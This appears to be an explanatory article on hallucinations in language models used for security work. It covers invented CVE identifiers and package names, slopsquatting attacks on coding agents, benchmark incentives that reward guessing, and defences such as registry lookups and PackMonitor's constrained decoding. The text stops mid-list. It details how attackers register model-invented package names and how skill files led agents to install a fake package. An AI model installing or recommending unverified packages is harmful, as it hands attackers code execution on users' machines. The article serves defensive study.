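# Hallucination in language models used for security work: checking by other models and restricting outputs

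## What models invent in security work, and how a check is scored

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Security teams use such models to sort alerts, look for flaws in code, summarise reports on attackers and propose what to do after a break-in. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys these uses. It cites an earlier survey on code security, which found that language models generally do better than older methods but have higher rates of both missed flaws and false alarms. Some of these mistakes are misjudgements of real evidence, while others are inventions, which are harder to spot because they look like ordinary findings.

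### Hallucination and out-of-scope output

A hallucination is output that reads as plausible but is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for plausible but false statements, so it judges output against the facts. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also counts text that external evidence does not support, so even a true sentence can be a hallucination. In its example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds a completion date that appears nowhere in its source.

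The difference matters in security because the two failures need different checks. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue identifies each public flaw by the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. When an analyst asks which flaw an attacker exploited, the model may give a correctly formatted identifier that nobody ever assigned. When a programmer asks for help reading an unusual file type, the model may recommend a package that is not in the public registry (a package hallucination). Both are inventions about the world, and a lookup in the catalogue or the registry exposes them. But if the analyst pastes in a list of the software on a compromised server, the model may recommend a patch for a program that is not on the list. The patch may exist and fix a real flaw, so a lookup in the CVE catalogue would not reveal the mistake. Only a comparison with the analyst's list shows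 that the server does not have the flaw.

Researchers often call these failures "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but they do not agree on the terms. Alansari and Luqman call output intrinsic if it contradicts the source document and extrinsic if it adds to it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. Theorists sometimes define hallucination without considering truth. *Innovation* (2026) sets out a framework that Kalai and Vempala proposed in 2024, in which a fact is a statement that the source documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. Even a correct statement about a flaw disclosed last week would count as a hallucination if the documents lack it. A published hallucination rate therefore means little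 unless the reader knows what the output was checked against.

Out-of-scope output is an answer or action outside the task the operator set for the system, whether or not it is correct. For example, an assistant that a company installed to examine suspicious emails may correctly answer a question about income tax, or an agent instructed only to read logs may change a firewall rule. Alansari and Luqman, following an earlier taxonomy, classify some of this output as hallucination because it fails to follow instructions. It is better to treat the two separately, since a fact-check would not catch a true answer to a question the system should not have answered.

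### Why models guess

Developers build a model in two stages, and Kalai and colleagues identify a cause of invented answers in each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. In post-training, developers adjust the model to follow instructions and answer questions.

OpenAI explains the hallucinations that originate in pretraining in terms of next-word prediction. The training text provides examples of fluent language but no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns. A pet's birthday cannot be predicted this way, so a model can only produce a plausible date if the real one was not in its training data.

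Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. They start from a yes/no task: given a plausible string, is it valid? Half the examples are valid text and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because one can count a string as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the yes/no task − |V|/|E| − δ

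where |V| is the number of valid strings. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of real text at that one threshold. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. That leaves the first term, and where no pattern separates right from wrong, the first term is large.

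As a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. CVE serial numbers seem similar, because they can't be derived from the flaw and many presumably appear in very few documents, but this is an inference from the theory that the paper doesn't measure. Package names differ a little because they follow naming habits, which makes a false one easy to compose. The argument applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, not only to those that predict the next token, so OpenAI's explanation for general readers is narrower than the theorem it is based on.

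Hallucinations can come from too little reasoning as well as from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model of the 2024–25 generation, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. More reasoning fixes that kind of error, but it doesn't help with a serial number the model has never seen. Incomplete prompts also cause hallucinations, and security alerts are often incomplete. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) gives the example of the much older GPT-3, which wrote fluent but fabricated prescriptions when it received incomplete clinical details.

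Post-training should remove the guessing, but Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence to how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstention is therefore never the best choice, however unlikely a guess is to be right. (Abstention means that the system declines to answer or act and asks for more information or a human decision.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

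OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it made almost three times as many errors. The comparison illustrates the argument about incentives but doesn't prove it, because the models surely differ in more than their readiness to guess.

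As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, which is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p is above t.

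### Current rates

The broadest public figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's benchmark of factual recall, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. The main score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and counts abstentions as zero, so a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. According to Artificial Analysis' web page for the benchmark, only three models scored above zero in the original paper, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

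Scores have risen a great deal since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score at 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The lowest hallucination rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. When the benchmark first launched in November 2025, the lowest was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable.

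The hallucination rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It shows how often a model that lacks the answer gives a wrong one anyway. A rate of 4% does not mean that 4% of all answers are false, and a model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

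If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which fits the published description, we can estimate how many answers each model got right and wrong. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, 68%, so its net score of 46 implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon would have about 59 right and 5 wrong. Roughly a quarter of Fable's full answers are therefore false, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. Fable is still better for a user who loses little by a mistake. Carbon is better once a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, and in most security work a wrong answer does far more harm than that.

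Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. Anthropic also found the new model less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs, a failure closer to the case of the analyst with the software list.

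The Artificial Analysis test covers six domains, including software engineering but not security. These rates suggest how current models behave when they cannot answer from memory. They do not apply to systems that can search a vulnerability database or read a network's logs.

### Two remedies

One remedy is cross-checking, in which one or more other models judge, or independently repeat, what the first model produced. The model that accepts or rejects the output is the checker. When a model judges or repeats its own output, this is called self-checking. Cross-checking has some theoretical support, because Kalai and colleagues show that writing valid text is in a sense harder than recognising it. But by their argument, recognising it is also hard when a fact follows no pattern and is missing from the training text, and a checker without a source to consult is then guessing, as the first model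 was. Alansari and Luqman find that methods based on a model's consistency struggle with subtle factual errors, and that methods based on its confidence often fail when it is confidently wrong. Checking errors also affect benchmarks. Four of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined use language models as graders, which occasionally mark an incorrect bluff as correct. Adding more checkers helps only to the extent that they do not make shared errors, meaning the same mistakes in the same places.

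The other remedy is scope restriction, which is any limit on what a model may return. The limit may be a permitted topic or an allowlist, a finite list of permitted values such as the names in a package registry. Software can enforce an allowlist after the model has written its answer or, through constrained decoding, while the model is writing. A looser form is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. Kalai and colleagues describe the extreme case, a system with a fixed database of questions and a calculator that returns "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is useless for most purposes. Alansari and Luqman note that models hallucinate less when they choose among predefined options than when they write freely. An allowlist guarantees only that the returned value exists,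 so a real CVE identifier attached to the wrong flaw still passes. RAG guarantees even less, because the documents may be wrong or out of date and the model may depart from them.

When either remedy blocks an answer, it is often sensible for the model to abstain. Security researchers have begun to test for this directly. Tian and colleagues describe SECURE, a benchmark for industrial control systems. It includes vulnerability questions that a model cannot answer without more context, to test whether the model recognises them as unanswerable.

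### Scoring a check

Three rates describe how well a check works. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check lets through. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it blocks. The residual error rate is the share of wrong outputs among those that pass. This is the rate that matters to people who act on the outputs.

Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker with a miss rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 5%. It lets through 20 of the wrong answers and blocks 80. Of the 900 right answers it blocks 45 and passes 855. A user therefore sees 875 answers, 20 of them wrong, for a residual error rate of 20/875, or 2.3%. The check has cut the error rate from 10% to 2.3% at the price of 45 right answers. In general, if w is the share of wrong answers before the check, m the miss rate and f the false rejection rate, then

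residual error rate = w·m / (w·m + (1−w)·(1−f))

The formula contains w, so the same checker gives very different results on different material. With the miss rate and the false rejection rate held at 20% and 5%:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 before the check | Wrong answers that pass | Right answers that pass | Residual error rate | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 931 | 0.4% | 49 |
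| 100 | 20 | 855 | 2.3% | 45 |
| 500 | 100 | 475 | 17.4% | 25 |

So a checker can look excellent with a reliable model, but when the model is unreliable, one in six of the answers it passes can be wrong. When only 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the checker blocks 65 answers, 49 of which are correct. As models improve, a larger share of the answers a fixed checker blocks are correct.

A miss rate is almost meaningless on its own, because a checker that rejects every answer has a miss rate of zero. A checker that blocks 80% of answers at random misses only 20% of the wrong ones, but 10% of the answers it passes are still wrong, the same share as before checking.

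In security work, the harm from a checker's miss or false rejection also depends on whether the model gave a warning or an all-clear. Suppose a model sorts alerts. If it calls an attack harmless and the checker agrees, the team has missed a threat. If it calls a routine login an attack and the checker agrees, the team has a false alarm. Both count as misses by the checker. False rejections also differ, since blocking a correct warning may leave an intruder in the network, while blocking a correct all-clear takes up some of an analyst's time. A missed intruder can go on stealing data for weeks. A single false alarm may take an hour to dismiss, but people learn to ignore alerts if false alarms are frequent, and an automatic response to one can shut down a working server. An evaluation should report the rates separately for warnings and all-clears, because pooling them averages harms of very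 different sizes.

The size of the harm should also decide how readily a system answers. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical for general benchmarks to base penalties on real-world harm, because the harm depends on the application and the users. A security team with one narrow task can do this more easily. If the team judges that acting on a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the confidence target is 90%, and the system should abstain below that.

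Developers already make this trade-off in their misuse filters, which block dangerous requests rather than false statements but can make the same two errors. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and accepts that its classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests. In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more of the requests it should have accepted.

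## Invented software packages, and the names that several models invent alike

Most programs depend on packages, which are bundles of code published by other people. Python programmers download them from the Python Package Index (PyPI) and JavaScript programmers from npm, usually by typing a command such as "pip install" followed by the package's name. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews a first upload. An invented package name is therefore dangerous in a way that an invented date is not, because a stranger can publish a package under that name.

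### From a false name to an attack

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, describe the attack. An attacker asks a model ordinary programming questions and notes which recommended packages are missing from the registry. The attacker then publishes malicious code under one of those names. Later, a programmer asks a similar question and gets the same name. When the programmer or a coding agent runs the install command, the attacker's code runs too. The attacker needs no contact with the victim and no access to the model beyond asking it questions. Registering a name is free, so the main expense is querying the models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, estimates that roughly 200,000 answers from five models cost about $1,160.

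In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that language models invent. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation introduced the word in April 2025, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. It derives from typosquatting, in which the attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package. npm rejects new names that are too close to existing ones, but this does little against names that resemble no particular package. Root.cz cites an analysis by the security company Aikido, in which about half of the invented names were pure fabrications, 38% merged two real packages and only 13% looked like misspellings.

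Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, tested whether anyone would install such a package. His March 2024 report, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes putting 47,803 "how to" questions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Cohere's Coral. Although the prompt told the models to admit when they did not know an answer, he found hallucination rates of 64.5% for Gemini Pro and 22% to 29% for the other three.

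One of the invented packages was "huggingface-cli". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool of that name, but programmers get it by installing a package called huggingface_hub. Lanyado uploaded an empty package named "huggingface-cli". Automated scanners also download new packages, so he uploaded a second one, "blabladsa123", to estimate their share. In three months "huggingface-cli" had more than 30,000 downloads that he counted as authentic. (The AI Incident Database's *Bar Lanyado* page gives more than 15,000, perhaps from an earlier count.) A press account in the AI Incident Database says the Chinese company Alibaba had put the invented name into the installation instructions for one of its research projects.

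The experiment showed that a package with an invented name can reach thousands of machines, but it did not show how many of the downloads began with a model's answer. A programmer who knew the command could have guessed the package name without help, and anyone following Alibaba's instructions would have installed it without consulting a model.

### How often models invent names

The baseline measurement comes from *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security in August 2025. They used 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of software repositories.

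Code alone does not reliably show which packages it needs, so the researchers collected names in three ways. They searched each response for install commands, asked the model which packages its code required, and asked it which packages would help with the original question. They compared every name with the registry's master list and counted the missing ones as hallucinations. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and at least 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The true rates could be higher, because this method misses invented names that someone has already registered. In all, the models produced 205,474 distinct false names.

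An attacker needs invented names that models produce repeatedly. When the researchers ran the same prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared in every run, 58% appeared more than once and 39% appeared only once, according to Root.cz. Most names therefore appeared either every time or only once, and an attacker can identify the recurring ones by asking the same question a few times.

Spracklen and colleagues also tested self-checking by showing models the names they had invented and asking whether the packages were real. Some models, notably ChatGPT and DeepSeek, recognised their own inventions with about 80% accuracy. That suggests a miss rate of about 20%, but gives little indication of how many real packages the same models would reject. If a model named 1,000 packages, 52 of them false, as the commercial average implies, self-checking would remove about 42 of the false names.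 If the model also misjudged 20% of the real packages, it would reject about 190 of them. The result comes from models of 2023 and 2024 and varied between them, so it can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

Churilov, an independent researcher, repeated the measurement in April 2026 on five newer models, using the same prompts. The first versions of his paper, from May 2026 onwards, reported 199,845 answers, false-name rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, and 127 names that all five models invented. A fourth version in November 2026 replaced all of these figures. The earlier versions had relied on package lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages, and had treated some correct code as false. A Python program often refers to a package by a different name from the one on PyPI. The package tabula-py, for instance, appears in code as "tabula", so looking up the shorter name on PyPI can't show whether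 the code is right.

For the new version Churilov checked each name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as absent only if all the checks agreed, and he compared creation dates to find packages that someone had registered after the model named them. The rates fell by about a fifth:

| Model | False names, share of package mentions | Answers with at least one false name | Refusals or answers without usable code |
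|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst by the first measure and best by the second, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. About 3.1% of its answers with usable code contained a false name.

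The best of the five matches GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 study, at 3.59%. Churilov concludes that leading models now do as well as the better commercial ones did two years earlier, and that DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model he tested, no longer lags. The comparison is loose, partly because he took names from install commands and the code itself, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models for lists of packages. The newer models may also have trained on the prompts, which have been public since January 2025, and that would make their rates look better than they are. The models answered from memory, and a coding agent that can search the registry may do better. All five are older than the Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4 models that now lead the Artificial Analysis benchmark.

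Small models still invent packages far more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) invented 35.6% of its Python packages. A version with 6.7 billion parameters invented 12.6% in Python but 44.8% in Rust, a less common programming language. Security teams that run a small model on their own machines to keep data private should expect rates closer to these than to Churilov's.

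### The names that models share

After the corrections, 104 names remain that all five of Churilov's models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct false names in his data, but adding up his counts for the five models shows that they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 false mentions, or 42%. So when one of these models invented a package, there was about a two in five chance that the other four had also invented it somewhere in the test.

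The overlap looks smaller when each distinct name is counted only once. For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of false names they had in common by the number that at least one of them had produced. The average was 22%, and the highest was 34%, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the false names came from a single model that produced them once or twice, yet each counts as much as a name that every model repeats.

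In 2024, Lanyado had already found 215 package names that all four of his models invented. Churilov suggests two causes for shared names but tested neither. The first is that developers train their models on much of the same public text, including tutorials that call a package by an informal name. The second is that models may apply a naming pattern too widely. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has internal modules with names such as "@ember/service", which look like packages but come only as part of the main Ember package. If either explanation is right, a developer that corrects its own model will not stop other models from inventing the same names.

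Models also invent the same names for skills, which are files of instructions that coding agents use for particular tasks. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) tested seven configurations of models and agents and found 410 invented skill names that at least two of them produced. These made up 15.3% of all cases, a much smaller share than among packages, even though the study counted names that only two configurations shared. About 15% of the invented skill names matched a real package on PyPI or npm, so the models apparently borrowed familiar names from elsewhere.

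An attacker cannot register every shared name. Only Ember's owners can publish under "@ember", and PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names. Churilov sent his earlier list to PyPI's security team and to the security company Socket, who judged that outsiders could still register 53 of the names, 41 on PyPI and 12 on npm. The corrected set still includes the 12 npm names, but PyPI's team did not say which 41 it meant, so nobody outside the team can tell how many of those remain in it.

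### Attacks so far

Public evidence of criminals exploiting invented names is thin. The best-known case is PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 malicious npm packages that came to light in October 2025. The packages looked harmless, but installing one fetched further code from an outside server, and that code collected email addresses and details of the victim's development systems. Underhill (2025), in *Hidden npm Malware Exposes New Supply Chain Weakness*, reports more than 86,000 downloads. Koi Security, which found the campaign, claims that the attacker chose names that models hallucinate (The Hacker News, 2025). Proving this would require showing that models were producing those names before the attacker registered them.

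The link is weaker still for a wave of nearly 800 malicious npm packages in August 2026. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) thought the names were either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages*, which appears to cover the same campaign, describes names that combine terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words. A simple script can produce such names without a language model.

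Churilov's data contain a firmer case, though a small one. After his models invented an npm name in April 2026, someone registered it with malware, and npm later removed the package. The order of events is clear, but the attacker may have arrived at the name independently. Between the spring and 7 November 2026, people registered 25 of the 2,282 false names, or about 1%. He did not inspect the contents of most of these packages, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to stop attackers from using the names. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had already hosted malware before the test. Those attackers may have chosen the names to exploit people's typing mistakes.

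Churilov's full list of shared false names became public by mistake on 30 April 2026 and stayed online for six months, which let him test whether attackers use such lists. Names on the list were registered no more often than other names. There were so few registrations that the test could have detected only a large effect, roughly a rise from 1% to 10%, so attackers may still have made modest use of the list.

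Invented names are also spreading without any attacker's help. In October 2025 a model invented an npm package called "react-codeshift", apparently by merging the names of the real packages jscodeshift and react-codemod. The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) reports that the name spread to 237 code repositories as people copied agent skill files, some of which told agents to install it. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) reports that a researcher registered the name to protect it and that downloads followed. Kovacs's *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers demonstrated that they could use invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants. The demonstration did not require a programmer to misread a name.

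### Asking another model, or asking the registry

Shared names can defeat a cross-check in which a team asks a second model for its own recommendation and installs a package only if both models name it. The second model may give the same false name, and the agreement then looks like confirmation. Attackers would also most like to register these names, because one registration can reach the users of several AI companies.

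It is not clear how often this would happen. Churilov compared the models' full lists of false names, not their answers to the same question, so the 42% is not a miss rate. The miss rate could be much lower, because both models would have to invent the same name for the same question. Requiring the models to agree would stop many of the rarer inventions, since 81% of the distinct false names in the 2024 study came from only one model. It would also block good answers, because two models can recommend different packages that both work.

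Another possible check is to ask the second model whether a named package exists, but Churilov did not test this. The closest evidence is the self-checking experiment, in which some models recognised most of their own invented packages as false. A second model might do better because it would not be biased towards an earlier answer of its own. But if a false name comes from tutorials that both models trained on, the second model may accept it too. It may also reject real packages released after its training ended.

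There is little reason to rely on any model's memory to check whether a package exists, because the registry lists the packages that do. On the day Churilov checked, a lookup would have exposed 103 of the 104 shared names, however many models agreed on them. Someone had registered the other name as an empty package. *PackMonitor* (2026) applies the registry's list earlier, while the model is still writing.

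Like any allowlist, a lookup shows only that the name exists. Spracklen and colleagues warn that an invented name passes the lookup once an attacker has registered it, and that the attacker can add convincing documentation to reassure anyone who looks further. A real package can also be the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of model inventions, and found all four on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats plain-text tables and has had no release since 2012, and the programmer needs tabula-py instead. A second model may be more useful for catching this kind of error than for guessing whether a name exists, because it could compare the registry's description of each package with what the programmer asked for.

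## Limiting package names to a registry while the model writes

A registry lookup rejects a false package name after a model has written it, whereas constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every next token that would break a stated rule. *PackMonitor*, by researchers at Tsinghua University, uses PyPI's list of names as the rule and reports that the rate of invented packages fell to zero on every model tested. The method suits package names and catalogued identifiers for threats and software flaws because the valid ones form finite lists that anyone can download, but no such list exists for most of what a model writes.

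### How the constraint works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. The software then picks a token according to those probabilities. If the software replaces a token's score with minus infinity before this calculation, the token's probability becomes exactly zero, and the probabilities of the remaining tokens grow by the same factor so that they still add up to one.

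PackMonitor limits the model to registry names only within install commands, because a limit on all of the text would let the model write nothing but package names. A parser follows the text as the model produces it, separates prose from code blocks, and looks in the code for lines that begin with "pip install". The constraint applies from the end of those words to the end of the line. If the line lists several packages, it applies to each name in turn.

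To find the permitted tokens, the software turns the registry's list into an automaton, a set of states linked by characters. Names that begin with the same characters share the same first states, and some states mark the end of a complete name. A token usually contains several characters, so the software follows each candidate token through the automaton one character at a time and blocks it if no link matches the next character. It allows a space or line break, which would end the name, only where the name is complete.

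The researchers used a PyPI list of 706,618 names. Building an automaton for about 700,000 names took 4.4 seconds, which is too long to repeat for every request. PackMonitor therefore builds it once and loads the stored copy in less than a tenth of a second.

### An example with three names

Suppose the allowlist contains only "protobuf", "tabulate" and "tabula-py", and a programmer asks how to extract tables from a PDF file. The right answer is tabula-py. The tabulate package only formats tables for printing, and protobuf has nothing to do with tables.

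The model writes "pip install" and a space. It may now begin with any token that starts one of the three names, such as "t", "tab", "tabula" or "proto". It may not begin with "pdf", because no name on the list starts that way. Say it picks "tabula". Two names are still possible, but "tabula" alone is not on this list, so the model cannot stop there. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only four tokens have any real chance of coming next:

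| Next token | Score | Probability without the constraint | On the way to a listed name? | Probability with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line break | 4 | 64% | no | 0% |
| "-pdf" | 3 | 24% | no | 0% |
| "-py" | 2 | 9% | yes | 73% |
| "te" | 1 | 3% | yes | 27% |

Without the constraint, the model would write a name that is not on the list 88% of the time. The constraint prevents this, but the model then recommends tabulate, which cannot read a PDF, 27% of the time. The constraint keeps the model's relative preferences among the allowed tokens and contains no information about what the packages do.

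The result would be worse with the real PyPI list, which Schipper found includes an unrelated package called "tabula". The software would therefore allow the line break, and the model's most likely answer would be the wrong package.

The constraint also cannot change what the model has already written. PackMonitor's example is "google-protobuf", a name that models invent because Python programs refer to the protobuf package as "google.protobuf". Many real package names start with "google-", so the software would let the model write that prefix. By the time the software blocked a token, the model could no longer produce "protobuf" and would have to finish some other registered name.

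### Tests on five open models

The researchers tested PackMonitor with HFuzzer, a tool in which one model (here DeepSeek-V3) repeatedly writes programming questions meant to make another model invent packages. They ran 1,000 rounds on each of five target models. These models have 6.7 to 8 billion parameters and came out between August 2023 and September 2024, so they are far smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026.

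The comparison included two common defences. RAG added the names of real packages to the prompt, and self-refinement asked the model to review its answer and rewrite it if necessary. The table gives the share of recommended packages that did not exist, and the time constrained decoding took relative to the unmodified model.

| Model | No defence | RAG | Self-refinement | RAG and self-refinement | Constrained decoding | Relative time with constraint |
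|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 6.17% | 0% | 1.13 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 1.30% | 0% | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 2.54% | 0% | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 4.34% | 0% | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 4.76% | 0% | 1.08 |

RAG made Qwen2.5-Coder slightly worse, with 20 false names among 600 instead of 18 among 553, but the difference could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that retrieved text may make a model overconfident, though they did not test this. With RAG, DeepSeek-Coder produced fewer false names in total (132 instead of 155) but more distinct ones (87 instead of 74), so an attacker would have had more names to choose from.

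CodeLlama's 1.30% with both defences is less impressive than it looks because the model named only 231 packages, compared with 1,004 when it had no defence. Constrained decoding instead raised CodeLlama's total to 1,514. The researchers describe the totals with and without the constraint as comparable. That is true of the other four models, whose totals changed by 11% or less, but the researchers do not explain why CodeLlama's rose by half.

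Limiting package names adds little time to each response. The paper reports 0.05 to 0.3 seconds, although its own figures show almost 0.6 seconds for CodeLlama. Self-refinement nearly doubled DeepSeek-Coder's response time.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on answers that contain only real packages, removed many more false names than RAG or self-refinement. On the prompts from the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, it cut the rate of false names from 16.14% to 2.66% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 26.28% to 10.27% for CodeLlama. But fine-tuning also lowered scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 72.6% to 45.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 18.3% to 4.3% for CodeLlama. The fine-tuned models also followed formatting instructions so poorly that HFuzzer could not process their answers.

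PackMonitor left every HumanEval score unchanged. This is weak evidence that it does no harm, because HumanEval problems involve writing Python functions and the constraint applies only after an install command.

### What a rate of zero means

The list that limits what the model can write also defines which names count as false, so a working constraint must score zero. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) make the same point about detectors in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. A detector that looks names up on PyPI gets a perfect score if PyPI was also used to label the answers, a result they call "degenerate". PackMonitor's zero still shows that the software works, since a parser that missed install commands would have let false names through, but it doesn't show whether the recommended packages are safe or suitable.

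The researchers say the guarantee depends on a complete and correct list. An old list blocks packages published since the last update and may still permit some that have been removed. Regular updates solve this, but they also add any name invented by the model that an attacker has since registered.

One possible way round this is to adopt a rule from *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which counts a package as real only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. An allowlist built on that rule would exclude any name that someone registered after seeing the model invent it. Leaving out newer packages would matter little for a model that answers from memory, because it has hardly seen them, but more for one that reads current documentation. The list would still include malicious packages from before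 the cutoff. PackMonitor's experiments used PyPI's full list, so they did not test this restriction.

The constraint also covers only some of the places where a package name can appear. PackMonitor's tests covered only "pip install" commands in a chat. Developers also list packages in requirements files, Dockerfiles (which describe how to build a software container) and the settings of automated build systems, but the tests included none of these, nor coding agents. The constraint does not block false names in import lines either, and a programmer who sees one may type the install command by hand. It could in principle support npm and other registries, but each needs its own list of packages and its own rules for recognising a command.

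Masking also requires access to the model's scores at every step, which a team has when it runs an open model on its own machines. A customer who receives only finished text from a hosted model would have to rely on the provider to apply the constraint.

Another weakness is that the published design does not let the model abstain. Once the model has written "pip install", it cannot end the line until it has named a registered package, even if none does the job. PackMonitor also allows a company to replace the PyPI list with a short list of packages it has reviewed, which would protect much better against malicious code but is more likely to contain nothing suitable. The designer could add a permitted entry that means "no suitable package".

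### Defences that do not enforce a list

Guided decoding also acts while the model is writing, but it adjusts the scores without consulting a registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares five such strategies with RAG and self-refinement, using eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and four programming languages. The strategies are:

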